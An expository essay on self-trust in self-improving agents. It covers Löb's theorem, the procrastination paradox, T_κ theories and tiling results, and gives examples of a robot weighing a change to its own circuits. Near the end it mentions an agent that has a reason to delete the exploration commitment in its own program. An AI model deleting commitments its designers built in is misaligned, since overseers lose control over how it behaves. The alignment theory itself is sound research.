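An agent that does nothing but rewrite itself every day satisfies ψ. On Monday it renames a variable in its program, after proving that Tuesday's act will have a proof of ψ behind it. On Tuesday it changes the name back, and so on. Each change passes, but the registers stay at 0 and the agent never earns the $20.

Agents with a single criterion can also fall into the procrastination paradox. In the version that Fallenstein and Soares give, an agent's goal is that someone presses a certain button, and it doesn't matter when. The agent can press the button now or do nothing and face exactly the same choice at the next step. It reasons as follows:

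1. If I don't press the button now, then at the next step I will either press it or have a proof that waiting is just as good.
2. If I press it then, the goal is reached.
3. If I have the proof, waiting really is just as good, so the goal is still reached.
4. I may therefore wait.

The agent repeats this argument at every step, so it never presses the button. To formalise the argument, Fallenstein and Soares make pressing the button the fallback and give waiting the value of whatever the agent will do next. Löb's theorem rules out the inference in step 3, so an agent that uses only ZFC can't complete the argument and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

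The rule ψ brings back the endless delay, but not the false reasoning. The agent that renames variables never proves that it will fill the registers. It can delay forever because its rule doesn't require progress. This is tolerable in the register world, where an agent that does nothing only misses out on $20. For a task that someone has to do eventually, the designer could add a counter that allows, say, a hundred internal changes between external acts. That would stop the endless rewriting but bring back a countdown, which would restart after each external act.

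### Three requirements that conflict

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff conclude that the obstacle arises only when a designer holds the Vingean, tiling and naturalistic principles together. Giving up any one of them allows A1 to approve A0:

- Without the Vingean principle, A1 can work out that A0 will write 2 and 6, and check the arithmetic itself.
- Without the tiling principle, A0 can use a weaker proof system than A1.
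- Without the naturalistic principle, A1 can use ψ and judge the change to its own program by a looser standard.

If A1 has to predict its successor, it gains little from a smarter one, and weakening the proof system at each step eventually prevents further improvement. The split criterion avoids both problems, so it may seem to be the option that gives up the least of the three when a machine's inside is easy to define. This is the best technical reason to keep the distinction, but it depends on there being no good way to satisfy all three principles. Researchers have looked for such a way both within proof-based reasoning and outside it.

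### An unknown number of safe steps

Another construction in the 2013 paper lets every agent use the same proof system and the same criterion. The system, T_κ, has an extra symbol, κ, that stands for some whole number, but no axiom fixes which number it is. T_κ has an axiom for each statement φ about κ:

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

A proof in the successor's system therefore supports a slightly weaker conclusion, with κ reduced by one. The criterion of action makes up for this loss because an agent acts only if it can prove that there will be no disaster for κ steps, counting the act as the first.

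Suppose A1 spends one step building A0. A0 acts only if it has a proof that κ steps, beginning with its own act, will be free of disaster. From this proof, A1 can conclude that κ − 1 of those steps will be free of disaster. If A1 can also show that the building step is safe, it has the κ safe steps its criterion requires. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. A0 can approve the next agent in the same way, so the design can repeat indefinitely.

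The axioms are also safe to add. If κ is 0, they have no effect, so everything T_κ proves is true when κ is read as 0. That makes the axioms true when κ is read as 1, so everything T_κ proves is true with that reading too, and so on for every whole number. An outsider can therefore conclude that there will be no disaster for any number of steps, but the agent can't. It can't even prove that κ is greater than 0, so it can't rule out that its guarantee covers no steps.

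The construction also limits what goals an agent can have. "No disaster for κ steps" is true when κ is 0, but "someone presses the button within κ steps" is false, so a goal of the second kind can't be provable for an unspecified κ. The method suits an agent that must avoid something but seems much less suited to one that must achieve something.

### Theories that count upwards

Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising sequence of systems, in which each agent can trust a successor that uses the *next* system instead of the previous one. The systems are numbered upward, so the agents never run out of them, and every system proves only truths. Löb's theorem still limits which statements an agent can trust its successor about. Each statement must be that some computable check succeeds at every time, such as "for every t, the AI has not destroyed the world up to time t".

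If a statement of this kind is false, a finite calculation can find the time at which the check fails. "Someone eventually presses the button" has a different form, since no finite wait can show that it is false. This difference may explain why the sequence can avoid the procrastination paradox.

Fallenstein and Soares rewrite the comparison of two infinite streams of utility so that it has the required form. Suppose the agent wants to show that an act is at least as good as its fallback. The steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, and utility at each step lies between 0 and 1. For any time t, the agent adds up the act's weighted utility through t and counts every later step as if it had utility 1. After two steps, for example, the later steps add 1/4. This total is never less than the act's true worth. For the fallback, the agent adds up the weighted utility through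 some time s and counts every later step as 0, so the total is never more than the fallback's true worth. The act is at least as good as the fallback exactly when the first total is at least as large as the second for all t and s. Each pair of times needs only a finite calculation, provided that the utilities and weights are computable fractions.

Such an agent can approve an indefinite series of rewrites with a single criterion. So, at least for discounted utility in a computable world, an agent doesn't need a looser rule for internal changes to overcome the obstacle.

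### From proofs to probabilities

Other researchers doubt that advanced agents will reason by proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) grants that agents that do so offer hope of provably ethical conduct, but objects that AI's recent successes came from a shift from logic to statistical learning. Fallenstein and Soares still expect self-improving systems to use formal logic when they need to be very confident about the source code of a later version.

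Löb's theorem doesn't carry over directly to reasoning with probabilities. For example, suppose an agent accepts any statement it thinks is at least 90% likely. It may be 90% sure of A and 90% sure that A implies B, but only 80% sure of B. Acceptance doesn't satisfy Axiom K in this case, so the proof of the theorem no longer works.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) makes a related point about *heuristic estimators*, procedures that estimate a quantity from arguments that fall short of proof. An estimator that trusts itself should raise its estimate when it is told that a good argument for a higher value exists, even before it is given the argument. The paper describes this self-trust as plausible because Löb's theorem and similar obstructions don't seem to apply. One relevant difference is that later evidence can overturn an estimate but not a theorem in a proof system.

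Avoiding Löb's theorem doesn't make every kind of trust safe. An early system by Paul Christiano and colleagues used probabilities to get around the theorem, but Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox affects it in almost the same form. The reasoning about the button requires only that the agent trust its later self enough, whether or not that trust comes from proofs.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives up exact self-verification and requires only that an agent approximately trust its successor over a limited period. This seems reasonable for a successor that people will replace soon, but it doesn't cover harm after the period ends. Some obstacles would remain even if Löb's theorem did not apply. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses the theory of computation to derive limits on agents that adopt a modification only after verifying it. Like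 Rice's theorem, these limits restrict what a procedure can decide about programs, but they concern the relation between an agent and its proposed modification.

Demski has lost interest in the proof-based approach for several reasons. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough, and that their solutions look much less suspicious. He also thinks agents are better described as maximising expected value than as searching for proofs. Finally, he would rather prove safety properties of a whole system, and show that they persist through self-modification, than require a proof of safety for every act. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, as it does for the two DupocBots.

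### Tiling without perfect knowledge

The robot that could solder its own circuits is an example of the probabilistic approach. The theorem about it relied on "faith in joint argmax", an assumption about the robot's confidence in its own future choice. An unsigned and undated technical note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens this assumption by allowing an error.

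Resting was worth $20 to the robot and soldering $19. If the robot underestimates the result of its own future choice by $2, it may value resting at only $18 and prefer to solder. The note's first theorem shows that the later steps of the proof don't magnify such an error, so a robot that misjudges its future choice by at most $2 never prefers soldering by more than $2. If the robot is also uncertain about whether it will coordinate its acts or follow its decision rule, the errors from that uncertainty add to the total.

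The note then considers an agent that faces the same kind of choice over many rounds and learns from the results. Under further assumptions, its average preference for self-modification shrinks to zero. But an average can shrink to zero while individual errors continue. If the robot strongly preferred soldering in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it would make this error only 11 times in the first 1,024 rounds, and ever more rarely after that. Even one such error could lead it to make a change that it can't undo.

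One of the assumptions is that the robot's choice on Monday tells it nothing about its choice on Tuesday. An example in the note shows what can otherwise go wrong. With the labels changed to fit the robot, the utilities are as follows:

| Monday's act | If Tuesday's act is C | If Tuesday's act is D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better than B whatever happens on Tuesday. But suppose the robot believes that it will choose D if it chooses A, and C if it chooses B. It expects 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B, so it picks B. An assumption that the two choices are independent would rule this out, but that assumption is doubtful for an agent that makes both choices with the same program.

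The note offers two ways to drop it. The agent can consider only policies where its choice on one day is best whatever it does on the other, and pick the best of those. This may exclude the best policy overall. Or it can commit to trying every combination of acts infinitely often, in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. The robot would never have to solder during these trials, because pretending to solder and then writing the numbers is worth the same as soldering and then writing them. An agent that acts only once can't use this method. An agent that acts many times would have to keep its commitment to explore, but Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent had a reason to delete that part of its program.

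As in the original theorem, the agent compares the expected utility of soldering with that of its other acts and doesn't need a looser rule for internal changes. The results still cover only a change to one entry in the agent's own policy, with its system for estimating probabilities unchanged. If a successor had its own system, the agent would have to compare its own estimates with those of a separate reasoner, and the note leaves that case open.
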